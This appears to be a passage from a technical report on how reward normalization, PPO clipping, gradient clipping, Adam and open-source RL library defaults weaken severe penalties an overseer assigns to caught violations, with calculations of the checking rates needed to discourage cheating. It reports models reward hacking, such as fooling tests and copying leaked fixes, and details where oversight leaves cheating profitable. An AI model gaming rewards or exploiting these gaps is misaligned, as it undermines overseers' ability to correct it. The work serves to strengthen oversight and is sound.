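Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out which objective this rule pursues. In a very large group, the mean reward is the success probability 1 − q, and σ is √(q(1 − q)). Without the division, the expected update is the gradient of the success probability, ∇(1 − q). Dividing by σ gives

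∇(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = ∇ 2 arcsin √(1 − q)

so GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √(1 − q) instead of the average success rate. Raising success from 98% to 99% on one prompt adds 4.2 times as much to this objective as raising it from 50% to 51%. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division increases the share of the objective's gradient that goes to very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

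Suppose the overseer checks every response, scoring honest ones 0 and violations −F. The plain policy gradient multiplies the push against violations by F. In a very large group, GRPO replaces F with 1/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the fraction of responses that are violations. This factor is about 32 when one response in a thousand is a violation and 2 when half of them are. The push against each violation therefore gets stronger as violations become rarer, even if F is small.

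Real groups are far too small for most of this increase to occur. In a group of eight, the lowest nonzero violation rate is one in eight, so a lone violation gets a factor of 3.02 whether the model violates on 5% of its attempts or on 0.001%. The film-recommendation paper shows that, with 0/1 rewards and G = 8, dividing by σ therefore stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant.

Yang and colleagues prove that, among groups with both right and wrong answers, wrong answers to easy prompts are on average punished too little. For example, on a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time, the exact centred advantage of a wrong answer is −0.95. In a group of eight, it can't fall below −0.875, because the wrong answer counts towards its own baseline. They also prove that dividing by σ doesn't remove the bias for right answers. A lone failure can be both amplified and punished too little,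 because it gets more weight than a failure in an evenly split group but less than its true rarity would give it.

### The break-even checking rate

Suppose that one response in a group is a violation and that its G − 1 siblings are honest and tied at 0. If the overseer doesn't check it, the violation scores g. It is the only response with a different score, so its advantage is +√(G − 1). If the overseer checks, the violation scores −F and gets −√(G − 1). With a checking rate of p, the expected advantage is

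(1 − p)√(G − 1) − p√(G − 1) = (1 − 2p)√(G − 1)

For any positive g and F, this is positive until p reaches one half. Without the division by σ, the centred advantage would average [(1 − p)g − pF](G − 1)/G, which is zero at the familiar rate of g/(g + F). With g = 1 and F = 1,000, dividing by σ raises the number of checks needed about 500-fold, which cancels the overseer's whole gain from making the penalty severe.

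*Audit Where Hacks Pay* extends the result to groups with several violators. It considers programming tasks with one test that a model can fool and a second, more resource-intensive test that it can't. Suppose that some responses in a group fool the first test, the rest fail it, and the overseer runs the second test on every response that passed. Li and colleagues prove that giving the caught responses any score below that of an honest failure exactly reverses all the advantages in the group. An overseer that checks whole groups of this kind at random must therefore check more than half of them to make the average advantage of fooling the first test negative.

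Checking responses individually lowers the checking rate needed to discourage violations when they are common. In a group of eight where the honest responses all get a reward of 0, an infinite penalty brings the violators' total expected advantage to zero at a checking rate of 35% for two violators, 28% for three and 25% for four, because catching one violator also shrinks the gains of those not caught. This benefit disappears as training makes violations rarer. At a checking rate of 30%, training on average discourages violations when three or more of the eight responses violate but encourages them when only one or two do, so an overseer checking at that rate can make a frequent violation less common but can't eliminate it.

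Variation among the siblings also lowers the rate, because an uncaught violation then stands out less. In the earlier group, with three wrong and four right answers, an uncaught violation that scores 1 looks like a fifth right answer and gets √(3/5) = 0.77. A caught one gets at most 2.65 in size, so the break-even rate is

0.77 / (0.77 + 2.65) = 23%

for an infinite penalty. The centred advantage would need about one check in 2,300 at F = 1,000.

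The rate depends on how many siblings earn the reward honestly. For a group of 16 that contains one violation, with the sample standard deviation and an infinite penalty:

| Responses that pass, including the violation | Advantage if uncaught | Break-even checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.75 | 50% |
| 8 | +0.97 | 21% |
| 15 | +0.25 | 6% |
| 16 | 0 | any rate above 0 |

When every other response in the group passes honestly, cheating gives no advantage, so even an occasional check is enough to discourage it. The one-half rate applies to prompts where all honest attempts fail, which is also where a model gains the most from cheating.

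The break-even rate, the share of violations that must be caught to make violating unprofitable on average, falls slowly as groups get larger. If an uncaught violation has an advantage of 1, as in an evenly split group, the break-even rate for an infinite penalty is 1/(1 + √(G − 1)), where G is the number of responses in the group. For 64 responses, that is 11%.

Davis and Recht show that increasing ε, the small constant that training code adds to σ, moves GRPO's objective from the arcsine towards the plain success probability. An ε much larger than F would make the divisor nearly constant and restore the penalty's full relative weight, but ordinary advantages would then be very small, and the engineer would have to raise the learning rate to compensate. At the tiny values normally used, ε makes no difference to a severe penalty.

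### A group mean with a batch-wide standard deviation

Some methods subtract each group's mean but divide by one number for the whole batch. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this when training agents to answer questions about several edited versions of a photograph. It gives an answer more weight when the model also answers the other versions correctly. All responses to one version share the same weight, so dividing by each group's σ would cancel it. *ViRA* instead divides by the root mean square of all the advantages in the batch, which preserves the ratios between them and changes only the length of the step.

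The same cancellation occurs if an overseer multiplies all rewards by 1,000 on prompts where a mistake would be dangerous, because dividing by each group's σ removes the factor. Using one divisor for the whole batch would keep those prompts a thousand times as influential as the others in that batch.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's raises the ceiling on the normalized size of a single extreme score from √(G − 1) to √(M(G − 1)/G), where M is the number of responses in the batch. With 128 prompts and eight responses to each, M is 1,024 and the ceiling is 29.9 instead of 2.65. If an uncaught violation in an ordinary batch has a normalized advantage of 1, the break-even rate for an infinite penalty is 3.2%, almost the same as for whitening the whole batch, and for the same reason.

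The larger ceiling also affects the other responses. With F = 1,000 and ordinary centred advantages of about 1, one caught violation raises the divisor to 29, so the other 127 prompts lose most of their influence on that step. They would lose none if each group had its own σ. The caught violation's seven siblings each get about +4.3, more than four times an ordinary right answer, including any that are wrong or are uncaught violations. The difference between right and wrong answers among these siblings also shrinks by a factor of 29.

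When rewards include no extreme penalties, dividing by the group's own σ may work better than dividing by a batch-wide σ. It did in the recommendation experiments by Li and colleagues on a model with 2 billion parameters, both for 0/1 rewards and for averaged ones, neither of which included an extreme penalty.

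## Limits that remain in the optimizer when rewards are not rescaled

Suppose an engineer turns off reward clipping and the division by a standard deviation, and trains on centred advantages. In a group of eight responses, one is caught in a violation and scores −100, and the other seven score 0, so the group mean is −12.5. The violating response gets an advantage of −87.5 and the others get +12.5 each, where GRPO would give −2.65 and +0.38. The penalty's full size now reaches the training objective. It then passes through PPO's clip on the probability ratio, usually a limit on the length of the gradient, and finally the optimizer, which converts gradients into parameter changes.

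### PPO's clip on each side of zero

For each token, PPO maximizes min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where ρ is the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one. If A is positive, the minimum picks the smaller ratio, so the objective is A × min(ρ, 1 + ε). A negative A reverses the order, so the objective is A × max(ρ, 1 − ε). Since ∇ρ = ρ∇log π, the gradients are

A > 0: ρA ∇log π if ρ < 1 + ε, otherwise 0

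A < 0: ρA ∇log π if ρ > 1 − ε, otherwise 0

Li and colleagues derive the same rule for algorithms that use one ratio for a whole response.

On the first gradient step after fresh sampling, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and the full advantage of −87.5 multiplies the gradient. On later steps with the same batch, the clip stops the penalty from lowering a token's probability further once its ratio falls below 0.8 (for ε = 0.2). This limit is the same for advantages of −87.5 and −1, although the severe penalty reaches it sooner. If ordinary training on one batch makes the tokens of an uncaught violation 1% more likely, and catching a violation makes them 20% less likely, the decrease outweighs the increase by about 22 to 1 in log-probability. The break-even checking rate is then 4.3%, however large F is.

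This limit is loose. A single long step can push a ratio far below 0.8 before the clip has any effect, and *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) shows that a ratio already outside the range can move further out. The limit also applies to each token separately. If each token in a 100-token response falls to 0.8 of its old probability, the whole response becomes about five billion times less likely.

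Nothing limits the gradient when the advantage A is negative and the probability ratio ρ is high. At ρ = 40, the caught violation's advantage of −87.5 has the same effect as −3,500 would at ρ = 1. A punished token can become more likely, which raises ρ, if the positive advantages of other responses in the group raise the probability of similar text, or if an older copy of the model wrote the response.

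The asymmetry can also be useful. Suppose all eight responses begin with the same words and the code weights every token equally. At ρ = 1, the seven positive terms of 12.5 on that shared opening cancel the one negative term of −87.5. If the opening's ratio drifts above 1.2, the clip removes the positive terms and leaves the negative one, now about 1.2 × −87.5 = −105, which pushes the opening back towards its old probability.

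Dropping the ratio clip would be risky. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip set at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a KL penalty.

### Dual-clip PPO

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the unlimited side of the clip while training an agent to play the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their system learned from games that many different versions of the policy had played, so ratios could be huge. Their repair, dual-clip PPO, changes the objective for negative advantages to

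max( min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), cA )

where c is a constant greater than 1. Two months earlier, *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) had put a similar upper bound on the ratio.

Once ρ exceeds c, the objective is flat, so the gradient is nonzero only for ratios between 1 − ε and c (*UP*, 2026). With c = 3, the ratio can amplify the −87.5 to at most −262.5. Dual clip therefore limits how much the ratio can amplify a penalty but doesn't change the penalty's original severity. This is awkward for an overseer, because if a violation's tokens have become more than c times as likely since the model wrote them, training on the batch where it was caught doesn't push their probability down at all.

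High ratios can also destabilize language-model training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on responses generated on volunteers' computers by versions of the model at least two steps old. The researchers saw spikes in the loss and the gradient that led models to collapse, and they traced much of the problem to the one-sided clip. Capping the ratio for negative advantages, at 4 in the main run, made training much more stable. These spikes occurred without severe penalties, since correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones 0, and an advantage of −87.5 would have made them far larger.

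Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, measured the ratios while training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The average was 1.0002 and only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40. Capping the ratio at 1.2 for negative advantages raised average accuracy on competition problems from 34.5% to 37.7%, while dual clip with c = 3 left it at 34.5%. They conclude that having a cap matters more than its value, but that comparison suggests the value matters too. They also prove a limit on each token's gradient, but the proof assumes bounded advantages, so it does not cover arbitrarily severe penalties.

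### Gradient-norm clipping

Training code usually limits the length, or norm, of the whole batch's gradient too. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) proposed the rule for networks whose gradients sometimes explode:

if ‖g‖ > C, replace g with (C / ‖g‖) g

The direction stays the same and the length never exceeds C. A common choice is C = 1.0.

In a simplified example, a batch has 128 groups of eight responses, and every response's ∇log π has the same length and is perpendicular to the others. Ordinary advantages are ±0.5, and the 127 ordinary groups together produce a gradient of length 1.0. The last group contains a violation that the overseer catches.

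| Raw penalty F | Batch gradient before clipping | Caught group's part after clipping | Other 127 groups' part after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 58.7 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

When the penalty F is 100, the caught group already determines almost all of the step's direction. Raising F to 1,000 increases that group's contribution to the step by about 1% and cuts the other groups' remaining contribution by nine tenths. Clipping preserves the ratios between responses' gradients within the batch because it multiplies them all by the same factor.

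A caught violation loses most of its weight relative to uncaught violations in other batches. An uncaught violation with g = 1 contributes a gradient of length 0.059 in an ordinary batch, so a catch can outweigh it by at most 17 to 1. If an uncaught violation contributes length u, the break-even checking rate cannot fall below u / (u + C), which is 5.5% here. This is the same formula as for clipped rewards, with gradient lengths in place of scores.

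When ordinary gradients are much shorter than C, the gradient from a catch can exceed them by more before it is clipped. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), a record of ordinary language-model pretraining, a limit of 1.0 clipped the gradient on only 0.16% of steps after the warm-up. But that run also skipped five optimizer steps whenever the unclipped norm exceeded 5, which happened twice. The same rule would discard the batch with F = 100 in the table, including the catch. Reinforcement learning can need tighter limits. *INTELLECT-2* clipped at 0.1 because gradient norms grew steadily in its larger models and a tight limit delayed collapse without fully preventing it.

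Some engineers clip each part of a network separately. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) describes a run in which an AI agent traced 17 of 18 gradient spikes to one component and gave each parameter tensor its own limit, so that a spike in that component no longer shrank the updates to the rest of the network. Separate limits would help less with a severe penalty, because the advantage multiplies the response's gradient in every tensor.

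### Adam's limit on one step

PPO code usually passes the gradient to Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to take steps of a predictable size. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

step = α m / (√v + ε_A)

Here α is the learning rate and ε_A is a tiny constant. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) If every earlier gradient was zero and a single gradient g arrives late in a run, then m = (1 − β₁)g and √v = √(1 − β₂) |g|. The size of g cancels, and the step is

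α(1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂)

When a gradient spike follows a long run of zero gradients, Adam moves a parameter in that step by at most 3.16α with the default (β₁, β₂) of (0.9, 0.999), or α with (0.9, 0.99), where α is the learning rate. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) used the defaults in a reinforcement-learning run with α = 10⁻⁶, so one isolated spike would move a parameter by about three millionths in that step, even if the penalty were a trillion.

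A run of growing gradients can produce a somewhat longer step than the isolated gradient that Kingma and Ba treat as the worst case. *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients* (Patitucci and Mokhtari, 2026) gives a limit for any history of gradients, provided that β₂ > β₁². This limit is the earlier expression multiplied by 1/√(1 − β₁²/β₂), which comes to 7.3α for the default values and 2.3α for (β₁, β₂) = (0.9, 0.99). If β₂ is much smaller than these values, a spike can fade from v before it fades from m, and the step can then grow with the size of the spike.

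The cancellation also keeps Adam's steps from depending on the overall scale of the rewards. Multiplying every gradient in a run by k multiplies both m and √v by k, so the step stays the same apart from the effect of ε_A. *CreditFilter* (2026) proves this and lists the exceptions, which include active gradient clipping and a change of scale during the run. Its formula implies that multiplying a steady gradient by ten midway through a long run makes steps about five times as long after 10 updates, but only 1.25 times as long after 1,000.

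An overseer that shrinks the ordinary rewards to get around a clip on raw scores therefore doesn't need a higher learning rate with Adam.

### The after-effect of a spike

A severe penalty stays in v long after the step in which it arrives. Suppose one parameter's gradients have been about 1 in size, with signs that average out, until a spike of size M arrives. With the default settings:

| Spike M | Step when it arrives | Weight of an ordinary gradient just afterwards | Weight 1,000 updates later |
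|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95α | 95% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.02α | 30% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.16α | 3% | 5% |

The spike's contribution to v decays to 37% of its initial value after about 1/(1 − β₂) updates, which is 1,000 for β₂ = 0.999 and 100 for β₂ = 0.99. Very large spikes slow learning for longer than that. A spike causes a smaller step early in a run, because v averages over few gradients at that point. For example, a spike of 100 at the twentieth update moves the parameter by only 0.5α.

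Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, simulated this with a spike of 10 among gradients that averaged 0.1. The running average of gradients recovered in about 50 steps, but the running average of squared gradients, v, still showed the effect after 200. *Adam under Generalized Smoothness with Second-Moment-Type Stochastic Gradients* (2026) constructs a worse case, in which one spike moves a parameter onto a gentle slope and makes v so large that later steps are too small for the parameter to leave the slope before training ends.

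Removing such spikes seems to help in pretraining. The *SPAM* experiments found gradients up to 1,000 times their typical size, and setting these to zero improved a small language model's predictions. The *SPAM* optimizer shrinks any gradient that is far larger than √v and periodically resets both averages. *Training nGPT* (2026) similarly limits each gradient based on its own history. These methods are meant for accidental spikes, but they would also remove most of the severity of a −1,000 penalty that an overseer set deliberately.

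### How far one catch can outweigh the misses

In the earlier batch of 1,024 responses, a penalty of F = 1,000 should count a thousand times as much as an uncaught violation. The table shows how much of that difference remains after each limit is applied, if gradients are spread evenly over the parameters and PPO's ratio clip has no effect. It includes the movement that Adam's running average spreads over later steps.

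| Update rule | Weight of a catch against one uncaught violation | Break-even checking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Adam, (0.9, 0.999) | about 475 | 0.2% |
| Adam, (0.9, 0.99) | about 175 | 0.6% |
| Gradient norm clipped to its ordinary length, with or without Adam | 17 | 5.5% |

Adam alone limits a rare penalty fairly little, because one violation is normally a small part of a large batch and its penalty can grow a lot before it dominates v, the running average of squared gradients. While v is high, later uncaught violations also have less effect on the model, which helps the overseer but slows all other learning. Gradient-norm clipping weakens the penalty much more. When it is applied before Adam, as it usually is, it also keeps most of the spike out of v, so later updates shrink much less.

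These limits break an assumption behind Becker's argument. A heavy penalty on one response in a thousand can have the same expected gradient as a light penalty on every second response. But in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li and colleagues note that gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers make the parameter step a nonlinear function of the gradient. Equal expected gradients therefore may not move the model equally far. The rare, heavy penalty loses more of its effect because it acts in only a few steps, each limited in length, while the light penalty acts in nearly every step.

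A severe penalty can still make a caught violation dominate its batch and point the step away from the violation. With Adam, that direction becomes less exact as F grows, because parameters with small gradients and those with large gradients both end up moving by about 3.16α. An overseer that needs the model to move further than one step allows has to catch the violation again in later batches.

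## What published pipelines and open libraries do with extreme scores

Each system's settings determine which of these limits apply. Developers of open models and training libraries have published many of these settings, beginning with OpenAI's first RLHF papers.

### OpenAI's early pipelines

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize articles. Their released code scales the reward model's output to mean 0 and variance 1, then whitens the rewards of each batch. They also added one hand-written rule, which gave a fixed reward of −1 to any story continuation with no full stop near the intended cutoff. This penalty was mild, because −1 is only one standard deviation below average on their scale.

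In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted the reward model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. InstructGPT's researchers did the same with their labelers' demonstrations. This doesn't cap extreme scores, because it moves every score by the same amount. If demonstrations averaged 3 before the shift, a response that scored −1,000 would score −1,003 afterwards and remain just as far below every other response. The InstructGPT paper describes no limit on the reward, so any limit in those runs came from the reward model's own range or from the optimizer.

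All three projects put the KL penalty in the reward.

### A catastrophic safety score in Llama 2

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe a pipeline in which Meta gave safety its own reward model. One network scored a response's helpfulness (R_h) and another its safety (R_s), both between 0 and 1. The combined score was

R_c = R_s, if the prompt was tagged as a safety prompt or R_s < 0.15

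R_c = R_h, otherwise

and the final reward was

whiten( logit(R_c) ) − β × KL

The logit, log[x / (1 − x)], reverses the sigmoid σ and recovers the network's unbounded score. Meta reported that whitening these scores made training more stable and kept them in balance with the KL penalty. Meta subtracted this penalty after whitening, using β = 0.01 or 0.005 depending on model size.

The reward drops suddenly at the threshold. If a polished answer to an ordinary question has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.16, the helpfulness score is used and the logit is +2.2. If its safety score is 0.14, the safety score is used instead and the logit is −1.8. A catastrophic answer with a safety score of 0.001 has a logit of −6.9.

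The whitening step then applies. Meta trained on batches of 512 responses. If whitening covers the whole batch, and the other 511 logits average 0 with a standard deviation of 1:

| Safety score | After the logit | After whitening | Share of violations the safety model must notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | −1.8 | −1.8 | 36% |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.6 | 13% |
| 0.000001 | −13.8 | −11.8 | 8% |
| Approaching 0 | Approaching −∞ | −22.6 | 4% |

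The last column is the break-even rate if an unnoticed violation scores one standard deviation above average. Whitening removes little of the penalty here because the logit has already compressed the scores. A response with a safety score of 0.000001 gets less than twice the penalty of one with a score of 0.001, even though its score is a thousand times lower.

If the code followed the formula literally, a strict checker that set the safety score to exactly 0 would make whitening return undefined values for the whole batch, because the logit of 0 is minus infinity. Meta used the networks' scores from before the sigmoid, which avoids the problem.

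Llama 2's training didn't depend on severity, because the safety model scored every response. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of unsafe responses, and 89% of flagged responses were unsafe. That 55% is higher than every figure in the last column, but it is an average over many kinds of unsafe response. A kind that the safety model never detects gets no penalty at all on ordinary prompts.

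### The group standard deviation in recent reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) kept the GRPO formula from *DeepSeekMath*, which divides by each group's standard deviation. It sampled 16 responses per question, so no advantage could exceed 3.87 in size. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of recipes for reproducing published runs, lists an unusually loose ratio clip of ε = 10 for this model. The clip's lower edge, 1 − ε, is then −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so the clip never stopped a negative advantage from lowering a response's probability further.

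*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), which describes the algorithm Qwen's developers used for Qwen3, also keeps the division but clips far more tightly. The algorithm uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios, and the Hugging Face recipe sets the lower clipping limit at 1 − 0.0003. If earlier updates from the same set of samples have already lowered the average token probability of a caught response by more than 0.03%, the response contributes no gradient. For a response of 1,000 tokens, that happens once its overall probability has fallen by about 26%.

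Other developers have stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the advantage as the reward minus the group mean. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, does the same, on the grounds that the division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) subtracts the group mean and then standardizes the advantages over each minibatch, so the ceiling on an advantage's size falls between those for a single group and a full batch.

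*DeepSeek-V3.2* combines centred advantages with a mask that can remove a penalty altogether. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the mask drops responses that have both a negative advantage and a high KL divergence, to stabilize training, and keeps those with positive advantages. If the policy has changed a lot since it wrote two violations, only one of which was caught, the mask can drop the penalty for the caught violation while keeping the reward for the other.

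The developers of these models chose their normalization for reasons other than preserving severe penalties. Their published rewards are mostly near 0 for a failure and 1 for a success, with small adjustments for format, language or length. Their reports therefore contain no example of a reward of −1,000 being converted into a centred advantage.

### Frequent checks and mild penalties in MiMo-V2.6

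Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report (2026) describes in more detail how a developer punishes violations. The models learned to repair software, among other tasks, and sometimes cheated by downloading a newer release of the program and copying the fix. Each batch had 1,568 prompts, each with a group of 16 responses. For most coding tasks, if a group contained both passes and failures, a grading agent read all its responses. If it confirmed that a response depended on a leaked answer, the trainer changed that response's reward from 1 to 0 and recalculated the group's advantages without dividing by a standard deviation.

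A confirmed cheat therefore costs exactly as much as an honest failure. The most negative advantage it can produce is −15/16, or −0.94, when the other 15 responses pass. The overseer gets no help from severity, so it has to catch most cheats. If honest attempts pass with probability h and cheating is rare, an attempt to cheat that the grader confirms with probability p earns 1 − p on average, compared with h for the group. Training discourages cheating only if

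p > 1 − h

The grader has to confirm at least half of the cheats on a task that the model solves honestly half the time, and 90% of them on a task that it solves honestly 10% of the time. If all the honest attempts fail and the grader catches the only cheat, every reward in the group is 0 and the trainer drops the group by default, so the model learns nothing from the catch.

Xiaomi paid for frequent checks instead. Grading of all kinds took 12.7% of the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger model, or about $330,000 of $2.6 million. Before training, another agent searched the task environments for ways to cheat, and engineers fixed what it found until it could find no more. Confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of responses throughout the final run. That figure leaves out any cheating the grader missed. It also reflects the clean-up as well as the penalty, so it doesn't show that a mild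 penalty would be enough without the frequent checks and the clean-up.

*MiMo-V2.6* handles malformed output and faulty tool calls by adjusting the advantages of individual tokens. Rules flag the tokens where the error occurs. If the response has a negative advantage A, its flagged tokens get κA, where κ is a setting above 1. If the response has a positive advantage, they get 0. Training therefore neither reinforces nor discourages a faulty step in a successful attempt.

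To stop the extra penalties from adding to the total negative push, the trainer multiplies the advantages of unflagged tokens in negative responses by

max( β_min, 1 − (κ − 1)S_flagged / S_unflagged )

where each S is the sum of |A| over those tokens in the whole batch, and β_min is a floor. If all these tokens have the same |A|, and 1% of them carry a flag, κ = 10 reduces the others to 91% of their normal size. At κ = 100 the formula reaches zero and the floor takes over.

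This arrangement would suit a rare, heavy penalty well. If only one token in 10,000 carries a flag, κ = 1,000 reduces the other negative advantages by 10%, while the flagged token keeps a penalty a thousand times the ordinary size. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have erased that ratio. But Xiaomi uses the mechanism for routine errors, and its gradient-norm limit of 1.0 would still restrict the effect of an extreme κ.

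Xiaomi's training software can also set, scale or subtract from the advantages of tokens that a handwritten rule or a judging model selects. In principle, an overseer could use this to give a catastrophe its own advantage after the group calculation.

### Libraries that clip the raw score

DeepSpeed-Chat, which Microsoft released in 2023, clips each reward model score to between −5 and 5. CarperAI's trlX, from the same period, clips to between −10 and 10 by default. Both include the KL penalty in the reward.

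OpenRLHF, which is still actively developed, has the same default range as trlX. Its *RL Training Guide* for version 0.10.2 says that the code clamps raw rewards to between −10 and 10 before it computes advantages. Ordinary rewards of 0 and 1 never reach these limits, so a user who adds a −1,000 penalty for catastrophes may not notice that the model is learning from −10. The user can set both limits to any values with the `--reward.clip_range` option.

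OpenRLHF clips rewards first. It can also normalize raw rewards with a running mean and standard deviation, an option that the PPO command on its project page turns on. It also centres advantages and divides them by their standard deviation, though setting `no_std_norm` skips the division. The PPO command collects 1,024 responses at a time. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, whitening 1,024 scores turns the clipped −10 into −9.5, a far smaller reduction in the penalty than the clip makes.

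OpenRLHF's other algorithms handle the standard deviation differently. Its version of GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, but its version of Dr. GRPO does not. REINFORCE++-baseline subtracts the group mean and also skips this division. OpenRLHF recommends it for reasoning tasks because it is robust to the scale of the rewards. Users who upgrade need to check their scripts because OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists new names for the old options, including `--algo.advantage.no_std_norm` for the former `--no_advantage_std_norm`.

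Some penalties in OpenRLHF replace the reward. If `stop_properly_penalty_coef` is negative, a response cut off at the length limit receives that value as its reward. The example on the OpenRLHF page is −0.5, about the size of an ordinary reward.

NVIDIA's library NeMo RL has an optional clamp with a much tighter range. According to *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, its reward scaling first limits each reward to a source interval, then maps that interval linearly onto a target interval. Both intervals run from 0 to 1 by default. If a user turns the option on without changing them, a reward of −1,000 for a catastrophe becomes 0, so the catastrophe is penalized no more than a wrong answer.

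### Libraries that normalize by group or by batch

In Hugging Face's TRL library, the GRPO option `scale_rewards` can be `"group"`, `"batch"` or `"none"`. The default is `"group"`, according to the June 2026 documentation. With group scaling and the default eight responses per prompt, no advantage can exceed 2.65 in absolute value. The documentation warns that without scaling, the size of each update depends directly on the raw rewards. An overseer who wants a severe penalty to produce a larger update would turn scaling off for that reason.

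The Hugging Face recipe for Dr. GRPO sets `loss_type="dr_grpo"`, which changes how the code averages the loss over tokens, but leaves out `scale_rewards`. Someone who copies the recipe can easily miss that the code still divides by the group's standard deviation by default, a step the Dr. GRPO paper recommends removing.

TRL also accepts several reward functions, each with a weight. Suppose one function checks whether the answer is right and another returns −1 for a violation, and the user gives the second a weight of 1,000. By default, TRL adds the weighted rewards and then normalizes the sum, so a lone violation in a group of eight responses still gets a penalty of at most 2.65. The alternative, `"normalize_then_sum"`, normalizes each function's rewards within the group, applies the weights, adds the results, and then normalizes over the batch. Because TRL now applies the weight after dividing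 by the group's standard deviation, that division can't cancel it. In a batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each, the maximum penalty rises to 29.9, the same as for other methods that subtract the group mean and then divide by a batch-wide standard deviation.

TRL's PPO trainer, which Hugging Face now classes as experimental, has fewer limits on the reward itself. *PPO Trainer* lists `whiten_rewards=False` as the default and includes no reward clip. The `missing_eos_penalty` option subtracts a fixed amount from the score of a response that doesn't end properly. It is off by default, the examples use 1.0, and the documentation sets no maximum. A large penalty would reach the value function at full size. However, the trainer follows the reproduction by Huang and colleagues and still whitens the advantages, so the ceiling on advantages still applies.

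In verl, the corresponding option for GRPO is `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo`, which is on by default. The Dr. GRPO instructions in verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* set it to `False` and also switch off the KL loss.

AReaL, another open library, has separate settings for normalizing rewards and normalizing advantages. Each can use the mean and the standard deviation of a group, those of the whole batch, or neither. Zeng, Fu and colleagues say in *PPO, GRPO, and Related Algorithms*, a guide last updated in January 2026, that AReaL divides advantages by the batch's standard deviation by default. They keep this default for backward compatibility and because the team has used it in work ranging from *StarCraft* to language models, but they acknowledge that removing the division may work better.

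The name GRPO can be misleading about how a run normalizes advantages. Zeng and colleagues list the batch mean and standard deviation as GRPO's settings and call this the original *DeepSeekMath* formulation, but the formula they give, like the one in *DeepSeekMath*, uses the group mean and standard deviation. In a batch of 1,024 equally long responses, a lone penalty can reach about 32 standard deviations under batch normalization alone, compared with 2.65 in groups of eight. If a run also normalizes rewards by group, as one of the guide's examples does, the group limit applies before batch normalization.

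AReaL's settings for RLOO, a related algorithm, preserve the whole penalty. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight scores −1,000 and the other seven score 0, its advantage is −1,000. Subtracting a group mean that includes the response would make it −875.

NeMo RL can bypass normalization for two errors, invalid tool calls and malformed thinking. If the user sets `invalid_tool_call_advantage` or `malformed_thinking_advantage` to a negative number, the code replaces the faulty message's advantage with that number. Both settings are off by default, and NVIDIA lists no lower bound for either. The replacement leaves the other responses' advantages unchanged, whereas a severe negative reward would raise them all. This mechanism would suit an overseer concerned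 about catastrophes, but it would need a detector for catastrophes instead of the existing ones for formatting errors. The library also offers optional limits on normalized advantages.

### Filters that throw away the group

Some training code filters out groups in which every response got the same grade, and in some implementations the filter also removes the most severe penalties.

The example filter that Zeng and colleagues give for AReaL accepts a group only if its mean reward is above 0 and below 1. This works when all rewards are 0 or 1. If a group of eight has four right answers, three wrong answers and one caught violation that scores −F, its mean is (4 − F)/8. A penalty of 3 leaves the mean positive, so the violation gets a negative advantage and training makes it less likely. A penalty of 4 or more brings the mean to 0 or below, so the filter rejects the group and the violation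 goes unpunished.

A similar problem can occur in OpenRLHF, whose filter keeps results within a chosen range. The example command for mathematics sets that range to 0.0–1.0. The filter checks `scores`, which a custom reward function returns alongside `rewards`. The documented example returns the same numbers for both, so a −1,000 would fall outside the range. The user can avoid this by returning −1,000 as the reward and a value between 0 and 1 as the score, though the clip at −10 still applies.

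According to NVIDIA, NeMo RL's filter keeps prompts whose rewards have a nonzero standard deviation. A severe penalty can only help a prompt's group of responses pass that test. Anyone who plans to use rare penalties should therefore read the filter's code before adjusting their size.

### The length of the punished response

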